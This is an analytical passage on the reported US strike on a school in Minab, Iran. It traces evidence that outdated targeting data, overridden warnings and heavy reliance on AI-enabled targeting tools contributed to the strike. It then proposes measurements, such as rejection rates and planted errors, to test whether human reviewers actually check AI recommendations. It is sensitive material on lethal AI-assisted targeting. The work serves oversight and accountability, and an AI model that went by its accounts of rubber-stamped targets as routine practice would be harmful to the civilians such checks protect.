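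The school had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school. A playground and sports markings appeared at the school years before the attack.

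The first explanation for the strike on a school in Iran was outdated data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published on 12 March, describes reported findings that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting information. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had looked into whether AI models or other software were to blame. The school had been taken for an Iranian naval facility, and the newspaper added that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data. In the same month, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources for the view in its title. It noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined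 to discuss the strike or any role AI had played in it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Reports in July complicated this account. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but that nobody saw the note and the military's systems did not share information. Cohen reports in the CNN story *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. His sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war.

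If that is right, the commanders in the Minab case had a correct warning in a database and overrode it. They trusted the record's classification of the site as a naval base and ignored information in the same record that cast doubt on it, so this was not a simple case of automation bias.

AI featured more prominently in reporting from September. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. At least some analysts had noticed the changes at the school, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database.

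The March and September accounts can both be true. People may have left errors in the database, and the software's speed may have meant that fewer of them re-examined each site. But the sources support some parts of this explanation better than others.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Missiles hit a school and killed more than 150 people, mostly children | Video, images, interviews and casualty research |
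| The school had its own fence and entrance years earlier | Satellite images |
| The United States carried out the strike | Open-source evidence and unnamed officials, without a formal American admission |
| The targeting data was years out of date | Unnamed officials, and consistent with the images |
| An analyst flagged the changes in 2019 | Press accounts of the inquiry |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | CNN's unnamed sources |
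| Heavy reliance on AI contributed | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg |

Several news organisations reported the old data, which makes it more believable. But some of them may have spoken to the same few officials, in which case their reports don't independently confirm each other.

### An inquiry that stayed unpublished

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. An official told NPR that it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). Cohen reports that the investigating officer gave the findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May its commander said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

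By early July, Congress still hadn't seen the Pentagon's report on the strike on a school in Iran. Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, but had published no findings after more than 120 days. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes a new demand on 13 July. Asked that month whether he would release the report, President Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

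Analysts normally assess a notable strike in three stages, ending with a thorough review of all the relevant intelligence, usually by the DIA. Cohen's sources said Central Command had completed the first two stages within a week but had not ordered the third, and had restricted access to the interviews. One source connected this to the previous year, when a DIA review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official instead told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay since April came from the need to examine failures that went back years.

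The full report was still unpublished in late September. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike had violated international humanitarian law, based on the available evidence.

A legal judgement may not require much knowledge of the software, since it concerns what people did or failed to do. Lawfare argues that calling the strike a mistake does not end responsibility, because forces that fail to take necessary measures, such as updating lists of protected sites, may have violated the law. Human Rights Watch considers the use of old intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, UN-backed experts cited possible American war crimes in the strikes on Iran, according to the newspaper that published Chennamkulath's summary.

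### What outsiders could learn about the AI

Outsiders never established what the AI did in this case, and descriptions of its general role differ. The Decoder, like Kane and Chaudhry, attributes the first day's roughly 1,000 targets to Claude. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons.

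A letter to Hegseth from Senator Kaine's office (2026) raises another possibility, referring to "preselected lists of targets" and saying the school was on lists of verified ones. If planners put the site there before anyone used Maven, the software may only have raised its priority, or may have had no effect. It may also have summarised the file and left out the warning that the data was old. Or its main effect may have been to produce so many targets that nobody had time to check them. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. The military had many officers, but it hasn't published how many approved targets or how long they took.

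Ordinary records could distinguish these possibilities:

- Dated copies of the target list would show whether the school was on it before the software ran.
- The ranking before and after each run would show whether the software had raised the site's priority.
- A log of the documents it retrieved would show whether it found the 2019 note or the warning about old data.
- A copy of the approving officer's screen would show whether that warning was visible.
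- The times of each approval and refusal would show how long people spent and how often they said no.

None of these requires anyone to understand a neural network. Opacity may not even have contributed to the mistake. A fully readable system would have shown that the database listed the site as a naval base, and a reviewer who trusted the database would have agreed. The institution's secrecy, which Deeks calls the outer box, kept outsiders from an answer. The records may well exist, and the investigators may have read them.

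### Changes to American targeting

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could help by comparing old and new satellite images of thousands of sites to detect changes such as a new fence or a playground, which people evidently did not do for every target.

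An AI check helps only if it uses recent images and somebody acts on what it finds. In Minab, an analyst had reportedly found the problem seven years earlier. Image recognition is also unreliable in conditions such as bad weather, where Maven's accuracy at identifying objects fell from 60% to below 30%, according to Air Force Times. An officer who knows that an AI has already verified a target may also look at it less carefully, so the AI check could partly replace the human one instead of adding to it.

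Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments and cases here support that claim, at least when the person approving the output has little time and no second source.

### Counting refusals and planting errors

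Armed forces could settle much of this question with measurements. The simplest is how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers reject only five, they have caught at most 5% of the errors. A government could publish the rejection rate for a whole campaign without naming a source or a target.

A higher refusal rate is harder to interpret, because a team that checks recommendations can have the same rate as one that refuses them at random. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, a team that checks them might refuse 125, made up of 80 bad ones and 45 good ones. Another team might refuse 125 at random and catch only 12 or 13 of the bad ones.

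To tell whether reviewers check recommendations or just approve them, somebody has to know which recommendations are wrong, and the easiest way is to plant errors. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and supervisors see how many the screeners catch. A military version could add a clinic still labelled as a barracks to the queue of targets, with newer photographs in the file showing that it is a clinic. A second team would have to block the planted entries before they could reach anyone with a weapon. Running the test on a separate copy of the queue would be safer, but reviewers might realise it was an exercise and take more care than usual.

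The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers caught 24 out of 30, their true catch rate could be from about 61% to 92%. Officers could also give some teams 20 seconds per target and others 20 minutes, or let some work with a nearly perfect system for a month before the first planted error. If the teams with 20 minutes caught no more errors than those with 20 seconds, extra time alone would not solve the problem.

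Forecasts need a different measure, because a minister's staff can partly accept a probability. As in the aircraft experiments, each analyst would write down her own estimate before seeing the model's, and then a final one. The share of the model's advice that she accepted is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (model's forecast − first estimate)

The test would measure how far an official moves from her own estimate towards the model's. If she starts at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 70% and ends at 45%, she has moved 25 of the 50 points, or half the distance. In some cases, the organisers would corrupt the model's inputs, for instance by including wagons stranded by a rail strike, and leave a report of the strike in her files. If she moves half the distance when the inputs are sound but only a tenth when they are corrupted, she is checking the output. If she moves half the distance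 in both, she is averaging the two estimates without checking. If she barely moves in either, she is ignoring the model.

Ministers are too few and too busy to take part in many such trials, but the people who brief them could. The organisers should follow each corrupted forecast to the final briefing paper, because an analyst's doubt can get lost on the way up, as the note about the school in Minab apparently did.
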